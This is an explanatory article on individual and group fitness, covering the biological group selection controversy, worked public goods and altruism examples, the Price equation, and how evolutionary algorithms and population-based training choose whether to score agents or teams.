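# Individual and group fitness in evolving populations of agents, and the group selection controversy

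## What do individual fitness and group fitness mean?

Natural selection makes a trait more or less common because the bearers of different traits leave different numbers of offspring. Biologists usually take the bearers to be individual organisms, but herds, flocks and colonies also differ in success, and a trait that helps an individual can harm its group, or the reverse. Group selection is change in a trait's frequency caused by differences in success between groups, and multilevel selection is selection acting within and between groups at once. Biologists have long disputed how much group selection matters in nature. Engineers who evolve populations of artificial agents (programs that observe a situation and act in it) also have to choose a level. They can score each agent, each team or the whole population, and the choice can change which behaviour evolves.

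### Selection and altruism

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in fitness (how well they survive and reproduce), and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' contributions to later generations correlate with those of their offspring. A population will evolve as long as all three hold.

The conditions for selection can be met without scarcity or genes. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth meet them if one strain divides faster. Lewontin allowed for cytoplasmic and cultural inheritance, and by the same reasoning a computer that copies a file of numbers supplies inheritance. The conditions do not mention organisms either, so replacing "individual" with "population" makes them describe how one population can increase its share of a species at the expense of others. Lewontin added that in 1970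 there was almost no direct evidence for the many claims biologists had made about selection on units other than the individual.

An individual's fitness is the number of offspring or copies it leaves, or is expected to leave. The definition of group fitness is less settled. It may mean the total or average number of offspring the group's members leave, or the number of new groups it founds. An insect colony whose members produce many offspring but which never splits has high fitness under the first definition and zero under the second.

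Selection at two levels can favour opposite types, as in a mould that Lewontin uses as an example. Some *Aspergillus* cells carry a mixture of normal and mutant particles, which may be mitochondria. The mutant particles suppress the normal ones and spread inside the cell, but a fungus left with only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant type while selection among fungi favours the normal type, and the mixture persists.

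Altruism raises the same conflict one level up. In biology the word means behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness by an amount c and raises the fitness of others by an amount b, and it doesn't imply kindness or intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses the example of vervet monkeys, which draw attention to themselves by giving alarm calls when they see a predator. A monkey that keeps quiet still hears the others' calls and runs less risk of attack. It is free-riding, which means sharing in a collective benefit without contributing to it. Within a troop, silent monkeys should leave more young than callers, but a troop with many callers should survive better than a troop with few.

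### The public goods game

The standard model of this conflict for more than two parties is the public goods game. Each of n players chooses whether to contribute an amount c to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) describes the linear version, in which every player in a group with k contributors receives rck/n and each contributor gives up c.

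There is a dilemma only if r lies between 1 and n. Each unit a player contributes returns r/n units to that player, so contributing is a loss to the contributor if r is below n. If r is above 1, the group as a whole gets back more than was contributed. If r were greater than n, players would contribute out of self-interest, and if r were less than 1, contributing would reduce the group's total.

Take n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. A player who contributes turns 1 unit into 3, of which 0.6 comes back and 0.6 goes to each of the other four. The contributor loses 0.4. The others gain 2.4 between them, so the group gains 2. (In the language of altruism the cost is therefore 0.4 and the benefit 2.4; the game's c is the payment before anything comes back.)

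| Contributors in the group | Payoff of a contributor | Payoff of a free-rider | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |

A player earns 0.4 more by not contributing, whatever the others do. No one contributing is therefore the game's Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, even though all five would be better off if everyone contributed. *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* defines social dilemmas by this gap between the equilibrium and the efficient outcome.

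In every mixed group in the table, a free-rider earns 1 more than a contributor. This difference decides which of them leaves more copies when members of a group compete with each other. It is separate from the 0.4 that a player would gain by switching from contributing to free-riding. The two differences can even have opposite signs. If r were 6, a contributor would get back 1.2 for each unit, so contributing would increase its own payoff, but a free-rider in the same group would still earn 1 more.

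### Evolution and learning in artificial agents

An evolutionary algorithm implements Lewontin's conditions. The programmer starts with a population of candidate solutions, say a hundred settings of a neural network, and gives each a score. The algorithm replaces the lower-scoring candidates with copies of the higher-scoring ones, changes the copies at random, and repeats the process. The random changes supply variation and the copying supplies inheritance.

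Biologists measure fitness by counting offspring, whereas in an evolutionary algorithm fitness is a score that the programmer chooses and that determines which agents have offspring. The programmer also has to decide whether to score individuals or teams, since no fact about the agents determines the choice.

Reinforcement learning changes a single agent during its lifetime and needs no reproduction. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formulation, in which an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The agent searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on the state, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent estimates the value of each action in each state. After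 every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action available next, so actions that lead to more reward become more frequent.

An agent that learns from its own payoff in the public goods game may keep contributing even though free-riding would give it a higher payoff. Mintz and Fu simulated five Q-learning agents in a game where a contribution of 1 returned 0.9 to the contributor, so free-riding was always slightly better. With a high learning rate and little weight on future rewards, the agents still contributed about 85% of the time after 500 rounds. Mintz and Fu attribute this to most of an agent's payoff coming from what the other members do. A loss of 0.1 is hard to learn from when the rest of the payoff varies widely. The payoffs determine the direction of the pressure on a learner, but how far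 the learner follows also depends on its learning rule.

Many systems combine the two processes. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes this as an outer loop around a heritable inner loop. In the inner loop, each agent learns through many small improvements. Occasionally, the outer loop replaces a weaker agent with a clone of a stronger one, and the clone inherits what the stronger agent has learned.

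The inner and outer loops can have different goals. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) write the inner goal as a loss, the error that training reduces, and the outer goal as a fitness, which is typically performance on data that the agent did not train on. Gradient descent requires a loss with a slope to follow, but fitness doesn't need a slope because the outer loop only compares scores. In their model, the chance of copying agent i is exp(Fᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Fⱼ) over the population, where F is fitness. An agent one point fitter than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

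The best-known method of this kind is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). It trains many neural networks in parallel, each with its own weights (the numbers that learning adjusts) and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that ordinary learning doesn't change). In the version they used for reinforcement learning, one cycle goes as follows.

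1. Score. After between one and ten million steps of training, the system ranks the agents by their rewards over the last ten episodes.
2. Copy. An agent in the bottom 20% picks an agent at random from the top 20% and takes over its weights and hyperparameters.
3. Perturb. The system multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, and training resumes.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy problem in which two workers try to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9. One worker learns from a version of the formula that leaves out y, and the other from a version that leaves out x. Left alone, each drives one coordinate to zero, leaves the other at 0.9, and stalls at a score of about 0.4. When the weaker worker copies the better one's position every four steps and slightly changes its direction, they reach the maximum, even though the true formula, which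 is the outer score, is used only to compare them. Most of the gain comes from copying, and a little comes from the changes in direction.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cycle to language models, training eight copies of a model side by side. Reward is the score for one attempt at one task, while fitness is the score of a saved state of the whole model on a separate set of validation tasks. Because fitness scores are noisy and frequent copying makes the population too uniform, the system replaces a model only when it has fallen well behind the best of its peers. A model that trails by less keeps its weights but gets altered hyperparameters.

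The eight models work separately and each is selected on its own score, so this isn't group selection, despite the name. A population here is only the set from which the outer loop chooses, whereas a group, in the sense that matters for altruism, is a set of agents that affect one another's results.

### Where a group's result can enter

When agents affect one another, the designer can use the group's result in three places: the reward an agent learns from, the fitness the outer loop uses to judge it, and the entity the outer loop copies. Suppose a group of five has four contributors and one free-rider.

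If the reward is the agent's own payoff, contributing lowers it by 0.4, so learning pushes the agent to contribute less. If the reward is the average payoff of the group's five members, each contribution raises it by 0.4, so the same learning rule pushes the agent to contribute more. But the shared reward is a worse learning signal because, as Du and colleagues point out, it cannot show which member's action earned it.

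Fitness works differently because it compares agents after they have acted. If fitness is an agent's own payoff, the free-rider scores 2.4 and each contributor scores 1.4, so the outer loop copies the free-rider. If fitness is the group's average payoff, all five agents score 1.6, so the free-rider loses its advantage, but the score doesn't distinguish it from the four contributors.

What happens to the free-rider then depends on what the algorithm copies. An algorithm that copies single agents may move the free-rider from its successful group into another one. An algorithm that copies all five agents as a unit keeps the free-rider with the other four. The entity copied may also be smaller than an agent. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), each agent consists of a policy network, which chooses actions, and a reward network, which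 adds a term to the reward from which the policy network learns. Five different policy networks play together and share one reward network. The outer loop scores a policy network by the return of its own player and a reward network by the total return of all five, and it copies the two kinds of network in separate populations. The system therefore combines individual and group selection. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) also combines them, but differently. Selection between groups shapes an environment and a mutation rule that the members share, while the members themselves are selected individually.

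One reason to distinguish reward, fitness and the copied entity is that the inner loop of learning and the outer loop of selection can work against each other. If an agent's reward is the group's average payoff but its fitness is its own payoff, agents learn to contribute, while selection copies those that learned to contribute least. If reward is instead the agent's own payoff and fitness is the group's average, selection favors groups whose members contribute, but those members learn not to. Selection can then have an effect only if the copies carry a trait that changes what or how the agents learn.

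The other reason is that when a system both rewards and selects agents by team result, any cooperation may come entirely from the reward. The experiment would then provide no evidence about selection between groups. To interpret such a result, one needs to know what each agent learned from, whose score determined the copying, and what exactly the algorithm copied. One can ask when selection by group results favours cooperation, and when free-riding survives it, in a troop of monkeys or a population of programs only after establishing these three things.

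## Why did biologists reject group selection in the 1960s?

In the first half of the twentieth century, many biologists explained behaviour by its benefit to a group or species without asking how selection could have produced it. V. C. Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at Aberdeen, turned this habit into an explicit theory in 1962. His critics questioned whether group selection was strong enough to matter and whether anyone needed it to explain what animals do. They persuaded most biologists that group selection could be ignored in practice.

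### From Darwin's tribes to the good of the species

Darwin described the conflict between individual and group in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that high moral standards give a man and his children little or no advantage over others in the same tribe, but give the tribe "an immense advantage" over other tribes. *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (2008), by David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson, who both defend group selection, treats this passage as the origin of multilevel selection theory. According to the paper, the founders of mathematical population genetics, Ronald Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane, agreed with Darwin that traits which benefit groups usually need selection between groups to evolve, but gave the problem little attention.

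Many other biologists wrote about what was good for a population or species without mentioning selection between groups. In a leading 1949 textbook, Warder Allee and colleagues claimed that individuals and populations are more likely to survive the more harmoniously they adjust to each other. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, wrote of behaviour that served the good of the species.

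A behaviour doesn't spread just because it benefits the species, and selection can even drive a population to extinction. Hamilton (1967) calculated what would happen if sperm carrying a mutant Y chromosome always fertilised the egg, so that males with the mutant had only sons. These males pass their Y chromosome to more offspring than normal males do, so the mutant spreads and females become scarcer. If one male in 1,000 has the mutant at the start and each female has two offspring, the expected number of females falls below one at the fifteenth generation.

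### Wynne-Edwards's theory

Wynne-Edwards argued in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962) that animals restrain their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food. In the mechanism he had outlined in 1959, animals compete for conventional substitutes for food, such as territory or social position. There are only as many territories or high ranks as the food supply can support in the long run, and animals that fail to get one don't breed, even if there is food to spare.

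Animals would also need some way to detect crowding. Wynne-Edwards proposed that many gatherings and displays, which he called epideictic displays, serve this purpose. One of his examples was the large flocks of starlings that wheel above their roosts at dusk. He argued that the display shows the birds how numerous they are, and that they breed less when there are too many. Neither fieldwork nor experiments have clearly demonstrated this mechanism.

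In terms of the public goods game, restraint is the contribution and the food left uneaten is the common pool. A bird that ignores the signal raises more young and still benefits from its neighbours' restraint. Wynne-Edwards knew this, but argued that groups of unrestrained animals would ruin their food supply and die out, and restrained groups would take their place. As Wilson and Wilson point out, he assumed that selection between groups would usually prevail over selection within them, and didn't compare the strength of the two in any particular case.

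### Lack and Maynard Smith

David Lack, an ornithologist at Oxford, had already explained small clutches without assuming that birds limit their breeding for the good of the group. Parents can bring only so much food to the nest, so each chick in a larger brood gets less. Suppose that 80% of chicks survive in a brood of five, 75% in a brood of six and 50% in a brood of eight. The parents then raise 4, 4.5 and 4 young on average, so a bird that could lay eight eggs leaves more descendants by laying six.

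If Lack is right, birds should lay the clutch that yields the most descendants for the parents, whereas Wynne-Edwards's theory predicts a smaller one. Researchers can test these predictions by adding chicks to nests, but they also have to count the parents' later broods, because raising a large brood may weaken the parents. Individual selection can also explain why some birds don't breed at all, since a weak bird may do better to wait for a vacant territory than to fight for one. Lack's reply removes the need for group selection in the cases it covers, but it doesn't show that group selection is impossible or weak.

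In a 1964 article in *Nature*, John Maynard Smith asked what happens when a mutation or a migrant introduces an unrestrained animal into a restrained group. Suppose one animal in a group of 100 is unrestrained, unrestrained animals leave three surviving young for every two that restrained animals leave, and the young resemble their parents. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained animals then grows by half each generation, so the unrestrained are in the majority after twelve generations.

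Selection between groups can preserve restraint only if groups containing free-riders die out fast enough to keep free-riding from taking over. It takes over if each such group sends a successful free-rider into more than one restrained group before dying out. Maynard Smith concluded that preserving restraint this way would require groups to be almost isolated from one another.

Wynne-Edwards's defenders objected that he had described continuous populations whose members stay near their birthplace, not separate groups. This doesn't answer Maynard Smith, who argued that group selection needs isolation whether or not Wynne-Edwards had assumed it. A better objection is that Maynard Smith's own model, of mice living in haystacks, made group selection unusually difficult. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9* points out that in this model a single aggressive gene in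 a haystack entirely replaces the docile one before the mice disperse.

Later models relaxed the need for isolation. Wilson and Wilson describe a 2004 simulation by Justin Werfel and Yaneer Bar-Yam, in which consumers on a grid signal when they are crowded and breed less in response. Both the breeding rate and the response to the signal can evolve. Consumers that ignore the signal gain locally but tend to exhaust their food and die out, while prudent consumers persist, even though the grid has no fixed groups. This supports Wynne-Edwards's claim that restraint can evolve through signals of crowding, though it isn't evidence that starlings restrain their breeding this way. Maynard Smith's argument therefore shows that group selection is weak under certain conditions, but not how common those conditions are in nature.

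### Williams on adaptation and parsimony

George C. Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) had the most influence on the rejection of group selection. Williams agreed with Wynne-Edwards that adaptations of groups can evolve only through selection between groups, but he denied that groups, by which he meant groups other than families, have such adaptations. In Prosocial World's *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, D. S. Wilson looks back on the book and accepts the first claim, which is theoretical, but not the second, which is empirical.

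The most lasting contribution of Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* is the distinction between an adaptation and a fortuitous benefit. Earthworms improve the soil for other organisms, but this is a by-product of guts that evolved because they feed the worm. Similarly, a behaviour may help a group even if it spread only because it helped the individuals that performed it. Sober and Wilson defend this distinction in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, though they reject Williams's case against group selection. They add that group selection can occur without producing a group adaptation. If selection within groups is strong enough to eliminate altruism, the resulting universal selfishness isn't a group adaptation, even though selection between groups favoured altruism throughout.

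The distinction undermines Wynne-Edwards's method because he often inferred group selection from a benefit to the group. It doesn't show how often group selection occurs. On that question, Williams relied partly on theoretical arguments that group selection is weak and partly on parsimony, the preference for simpler explanations. He argued that biologists shouldn't invoke selection among groups if selection among individuals can account for a behaviour.

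Wilson and Wilson object that parsimony can't replace measurement, since no ecologist would decide whether predation or competition limits a population by asking which is simpler. Their objection is right when both processes are plausible, but parsimony still puts the burden of proof on someone who has shown only that a behaviour is good for the group.

Wilson and Wilson's own example of lions shows how hard that burden is to meet. Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer reported in 1995 that some lionesses lead the defence of a territory while others hang back and share the benefit. The two researchers looked for an advantage that leaders gain within the pride and found none. Wilson and Wilson conclude that selection between prides is the most likely explanation. But failing to find an advantage within prides is weaker evidence than a measurement showing that prides with more leaders reproduce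 more.

### Relatives, replicators and vehicles

In 1964, W. D. Hamilton offered another way to explain altruism. A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread because the relatives tend to carry it too. Birch and Okasha (2015) illustrate the idea with Haldane's reported quip that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. In Hamilton's theory, altruism that lowers the altruist's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b spreads if Rb > c, where R is their relatedness. For full siblings R is 1/2, so the recipient must gain more than twice what the altruist loses. For first cousins R is 1/8, so the recipient must gain more than eight times the loss.

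Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he, Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain discussed Wynne-Edwards's and Hamilton's theories one evening in Oxford. They judged Wynne-Edwards's ideas interesting but basically false, and Hamilton's important and right. They came up with the term "kin selection" to distinguish the two.

Hamilton's theory of kin selection made group selection seem unnecessary for explaining help among relatives, which includes many of the best-known cases of altruism. But it gave no reason to think that selection between groups of unrelated animals was impossible. Biologists also disagreed about whether kin selection was an alternative to group selection or a form of it. Dawkins (1979) listed the second view among twelve misunderstandings of kin selection, although Hamilton had come to accept it by 1975.

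Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) brought the case against group selection to a wide audience. He later distinguished replicators from vehicles, which clarifies the limits of what the gene's-eye view establishes. A replicator is something that leaves copies of itself, such as a gene. A vehicle is a larger unit that carries replicators, such as an animal's body, and its success affects how many copies they leave. An animal isn't a replicator because sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes every generation, but its genes can persist as copies for thousands of generations.

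Selection can act on groups even if the gene is the unit of selection, though many readers inferred that it couldn't. The same reasoning would exclude the individual animal. A gene can spread because its carriers outcompete other members of their group, or because groups with many carriers outcompete other groups. Sober and Wilson quote a 1982 passage in which Dawkins allowed that a group selectionist could treat groups as vehicles. Dawkins still doubted that groups make good vehicles, since their members come and go. That is a claim about the strength of group selection, and it needs the same kind of evidence as Maynard Smith's.

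### The test by sex ratios

In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Sober credits Williams with seeing that biologists could use sex ratios to test individual selection against group selection. The prediction for individual selection comes from Fisher. If males are rarer than females, a newborn male can expect more offspring than a newborn female, so parents inclined to produce sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears at a ratio of one to one. The same reasoning applies if females are rarer.

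A group's growth depends mainly on how many females it has, because one male can fertilise several. Selection between groups should therefore favour an excess of daughters. Williams found that the sex ratios he knew of were close to 1:1 and took this as evidence against group selection.

Hamilton pointed out a year later that Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population, which isn't true of many insects. He considered a species in which n females lay their eggs on a host, the offspring mate only with others from that host, and the mated daughters fly off to find new hosts. Brothers then compete with each other for the same few mates, so a mother gains less from an extra son. Hamilton calculated that the proportion of sons should settle at (n − 1)/2n, which is a quarter for two mothers and 45% for ten, and approaches a half as n grows. For a single mother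 the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

In a simple example, each host has two mothers with 20 offspring each. One type of mother has 5 sons and 15 daughters, and the other has 10 of each. Every daughter mates once, and a mother's success is the number of matings her children take part in.

| Mothers on the host | Daughters produced | Success of a mother with 5 sons | Success of a mother with 10 sons |
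|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 5 sons | 30 | 30 | – |
| One of each type | 25 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Both have 10 sons | 20 | – | 20 |

When the two types share a host, the mother with 10 sons does better. But hosts with more daughters send out more females to found the next generation. If the mothers meet at random, the type with 5 sons has the higher average success and spreads, even though it does worse on every host where both types occur.

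Biologists have since found many species with more females than males. Robert Colwell argued in *Nature* in 1981 that group selection is involved in the evolution of these sex ratios, and Leticia Avilés raised the possibility for a social spider in 1986. According to Wilson and Wilson, Williams moved back towards multilevel selection in the 1990s because of these ratios and evidence from disease organisms.

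The same result can also be read as individual selection. Whichever type her partner is, a mother has 3.3 more descendants if she produces 5 sons rather than 10. She has 30 instead of 26.7 with one type of partner, and 23.3 instead of 20 with the other. People who call a trait individually advantageous when it increases the bearer's own number of descendants will see individual selection here, while those who compare mothers on the same host will see selection between groups overcoming selection within them.

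Genes that pass only from mother to daughter can also cause an excess of females, because they favour more daughters whatever the structure of the population (Frank 1986). The evidence for group selection is therefore strongest where the excess also varies with the number of mothers, as Hamilton's formula predicts. Even this evidence gives little support to Wynne-Edwards, because groups that form on a host and mix again after one generation are very different from lasting populations of birds.

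### The revival

D. S. Wilson began the revival of group selection in 1975 with a model of trait groups, temporary groups within which individuals affect one another's fitness. In 1994 he and Sober argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that the critics had overstated their case, and that biologists could not ignore selection between groups without measuring it. They kept Williams's rule that an adaptation of groups requires such selection, but they didn't defend Wynne-Edwards's assumption that it usually prevails.

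In their view, part of the critics' mistake was how they calculated individual fitness. The critics averaged a type's success over all groups, found that the type with the highest average spread, and called the result individual selection. By this method the mothers with 5 sons are individually fitter, and the average hides the fact that they lose on every mixed host. Any type that selection makes more common has the higher average fitness, so this definition rules out group selection as the explanation, whatever the animals do.

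Wilson and Sober also had to define a group, since otherwise any difference between herds might look like group selection. Suppose some herds consist of fast zebras and others of slow ones, and a zebra's survival depends only on its own speed. Fitness then differs only between herds, but they deny that this is group selection. They count a set of animals as a group with respect to a trait only if its members' fitness depends on one another's version of that trait.

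Most biologists who study behaviour remained unconvinced, and many regarded the new models as kin selection under another name. Wilson and Wilson claim, without giving examples, that colleagues' papers and grant proposals were rejected when they referred to multilevel selection and accepted after being restated in other terms. By the 1990s, much of the disagreement was about how to describe a process whose outcome both sides could predict.

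## How can a trait lose inside every group and still spread?

In Hamilton's example of mothers sharing a host, the type with 5 sons did worse on every mixed host but still spread. Altruism can spread in the same way. D. S. Wilson showed this in *Levels of Selection* (1989) with a numerical example of two groups, and he and Sober used the same numbers in *Unto Others* (1998).

### Two groups of 100

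An individual in Wilson's example leaves 10 offspring if it neither gives nor receives help. An altruist gives up one offspring (c = 1) so that another member of its group has five more (b = 5). It picks the recipient at random, so on average the other 99 members share the benefit equally. Offspring are always the same type as their parent.

In a group with a altruists, a selfish member can receive help from all of them, but an altruist can receive it only from the other a − 1. Their expected numbers of offspring are:

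- altruist: 10 − 1 + 5(a − 1)/99
- selfish: 10 + 5a/99

The selfish member's fitness is always higher by 1 + 5/99, or about 1.05. Suppose group 1 has 20 altruists and group 2 has 80.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists before | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per selfish member | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
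| Altruists after | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the two groups combined. Each altruist adds a net four offspring to its group's output, so group 2, which has most of the altruists, produces 240 more offspring than group 1. In a single group of 100 with 50 altruists, by contrast, their share falls from 50% to 47.8%.

Wilson drew three necessary conditions from the example: there must be more than one group, the groups must differ in their proportion of altruists, and groups with more altruists must produce more offspring. Even then, altruism spreads only if the difference in output between groups is large enough to outweigh the altruists' losses within them. Bacteria can meet the conditions too. In *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, de Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013) found that cooperators lost share in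 every mixed colony, while colonies with more cooperators tended to grow larger.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend holds in every part of a data set but disappears or reverses in the total. Sober and Wilson compared their model to graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women seemed to be at a disadvantage overall although no department discriminated against them. In their simplified version, 90 women and 10 men apply to a department that accepts 30% of its applicants, while 10 women and 90 men apply to one that accepts 60%. Each department treats men and women alike, but 57 of the 100 men get in and only 33 of the 100 women. Altruists are like the men because most of them are in groups where everyone does well.

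Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, argues that the comparison with Berkeley admissions is mistaken. An applicant's sex had no effect on admission at Berkeley, and only seemed to because men and women applied to different departments. Altruism does affect reproduction, both the altruist's own and that of its neighbours. This criticism is fair if the analogy is meant as an explanation, because the departments' acceptance rates didn't depend on who applied, whereas the altruists themselves make group 2 productive. But statisticians use the term Simpson's paradox to describe only the reversal, which does occur in Wilson's table.

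Gildenhuys also disputes Sober and Wilson's statement that the overall bias arises because the departments contribute unequal numbers of successful applicants. In his counterexample, a physics department accepts 50 of 83 applicants and an English department accepts 50 of 125, with almost no difference between the sexes' acceptance rates in either. Overall, 56 of 104 men are accepted but only 44 of 104 women. This refutes the statement as worded but leaves the model largely intact. The departments still accept different proportions of their applicants, 60% and 40%, and the acceptance rate corresponds to a group's offspring per member. Wilson's two groups start at the same size, so equal outputs would mean equal offspring per member, and altruists would lose overall.

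### Why the gain may not last

Wilson noted that adding the two groups together makes biological sense only if their members mix or the groups compete to found new groups. Suppose instead that food limits each group to 100 members, and that each loses its surplus separately. Altruists then make up 18.4% of one group and 78.7% of the other, or 48.6% overall, which is less than at the start.

Suppose next that both groups grow without limit and never mix, with each altruist's help still spread over its whole group. Group 2 makes up more and more of the total, so the altruists' overall share keeps rising for a while, reaching about 59% after eight generations, even as their share within group 2 falls. Once nearly everyone belongs to group 2, the overall share falls too, and altruism eventually disappears. Dawkins called the spread of free-riders inside a group "subversion from within". The Stanford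 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the main weakness that biologists of the 1960s saw in group selection.

Mixing can prevent this, but only if the new groups again differ in their share of altruists. If both groups merge and then split into new groups that each contain 51.6% altruists, the altruists lose in the next generation as they would in a single group.

A trait can also keep spreading if groups with more of it start more new groups. Wilson's example is the myxoma virus, which Australia used against rabbits. The viruses in one infected rabbit are a group. Fast-multiplying strains outcompete slower ones inside a rabbit but kill it sooner. The mosquitoes that carry the virus bite only living rabbits, so slower strains have longer to reach new rabbits. Within a few years, the virus had become less lethal.

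### The Price equation

Gildenhuys also objects that Sober and Wilson explain the result by group fitness but never use a value for it in their calculation. He instead counts the effects of altruism by who receives the help. Across both groups, altruism adds 238 offspring to the altruists, after subtracting the offspring they lose by helping, and 162 to the selfish members. This gives the same 51.6% without using group fitness.

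The same calculation can also be done with group fitness in it, using an equation that George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972. Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, gives it in terms of actual numbers of offspring. The symbols are:

- z, an individual's trait, here 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish member, so that the average of z is the share of altruists;
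- w, the individual's number of offspring;
- Z and W, the averages of z and w within a group;
- z̄ and w̄, their averages over the whole population;
- Δz̄, the change in z̄ from one generation to the next;
- E, an average, and Cov, a covariance. Cov(x, y) is E(xy) − E(x)E(y), which is positive if high values of x tend to go with high values of y.

For groups of equal size, the derivation takes four steps.

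1. A parent with w offspring counts w times in the next generation, and its offspring share its trait. The new average of the trait is therefore E(wz)/w̄.
2. Subtracting the old average and multiplying by w̄ gives w̄Δz̄ = E(wz) − w̄z̄. By the definition of covariance, this is Cov(w, z).
3. Within a single group, the same definition makes the average of wz equal to WZ + Cov_g(w, z), where Cov_g is the covariance among that group's members.
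4. Averaging over the groups gives E(wz) = E(WZ) + E[Cov_g(w, z)]. Since w̄ is the average of W and z̄ is the average of Z, subtracting w̄z̄ turns E(WZ) into Cov(W, Z).

The result is the two-level Price equation:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_g(w, z)]

The first term on the right is the between-group part and the second is the within-group part. In Wilson's example, W is 10.8 in group 1 and 13.2 in group 2, each 1.2 from the mean of 12. Z is 0.2 and 0.8, each 0.3 from the mean of 0.5. The between-group part is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = +0.36.

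Within a group, the covariance is the share of altruists times the share of selfish members times the difference in offspring (altruists' average minus selfish members' average). This is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−1.05) = −0.168 in each group. The between-group and within-group parts add up to 0.192. Dividing by the mean fitness of 12 gives 0.016, which is the rise in the altruists' overall share from 50% to 51.6%.

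If groups differ in size, larger ones get more weight in the averages. If offspring can differ from their parents, for instance through mutation, the full equation has another term, the average of w times the difference between offspring and parent.

*The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* calls the equation "a simple statistical identity". It follows from the definitions of average and covariance, so no observation could contradict it. Okasha (2004) points out in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* that it would work just as well for groups that an investigator had made up. Including group fitness in the calculation therefore doesn't answer Gildenhuys's question of whether group fitness causes anything.

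### Two meanings of group fitness

W is the average number of offspring that a group's members leave. When group fitness is defined this way, John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler call selection between groups multilevel selection 1 (MLS1). In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it produces.

According to Okasha, MLS1 explains why one type of individual becomes more common in a population divided into groups, while MLS2 explains why one type of group becomes more common. Wilson's example is a case of MLS1, like most models of group selection. Group 2 has a fitness of 13.2 offspring per member, but if the groups then dissolve and their members mix, neither group has any daughter groups to count.

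One of Gildenhuys's complaints is that the fitter groups in Sober and Wilson's model don't produce groups, whereas fitter individuals in Darwin's theory produce more individuals. He is right that the model doesn't explain how groups could evolve by descent from other groups, but it was meant to explain how altruistic individuals spread, and MLS1 is enough for that.

According to Bourrat, Andy Gardner tried to do without the distinction by defining a group's fitness as its expected long-term genetic contribution to future generations. Bourrat thinks this works only in some cases.

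### Group differences without group effects

The main objection to using the Price equation to measure group selection is that the between-group part can be nonzero even if groups have no effect on their members. Suppose that tall animals leave 11 offspring and short ones leave 10, whichever group they are in. One group of 100 has 20 tall members and another has 80. The groups' shares of tall members, 0.2 and 0.8, are each 0.3 from the mean, and so are their average outputs, 10.2 and 10.8. The between-group part is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The within-group part is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16, the product of the two types' shares in each group and the one extra offspring that a tall animal leaves.

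The between-group term is therefore 0.09 of the total change of 0.25, or more than a third. Yet moving the animals between groups at random would not change how many offspring any of them leaves. The second group does better only because it has more tall animals. Sober used height to make this point in 1984, and it is a statistical version of Williams's distinction between a group adaptation and a fortuitous benefit.

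Heisler and Damuth proposed a different method in 1987, contextual analysis, which they took from the social sciences. Social scientists had used it to separate the effect of a person's own characteristics from the effect of the person's surroundings. Applied to selection, it fits the following equation to the data:

w = α + β₁z + β₂Z + e

Here α is a constant and e is the error, which the fit minimizes. β₁ measures how much an individual's fitness changes with its own trait when its group's average stays the same, and β₂ measures how much it changes with the group's average when the individual's own trait stays the same. By this method, there is group selection only if β₂ differs from zero and the groups differ in Z.

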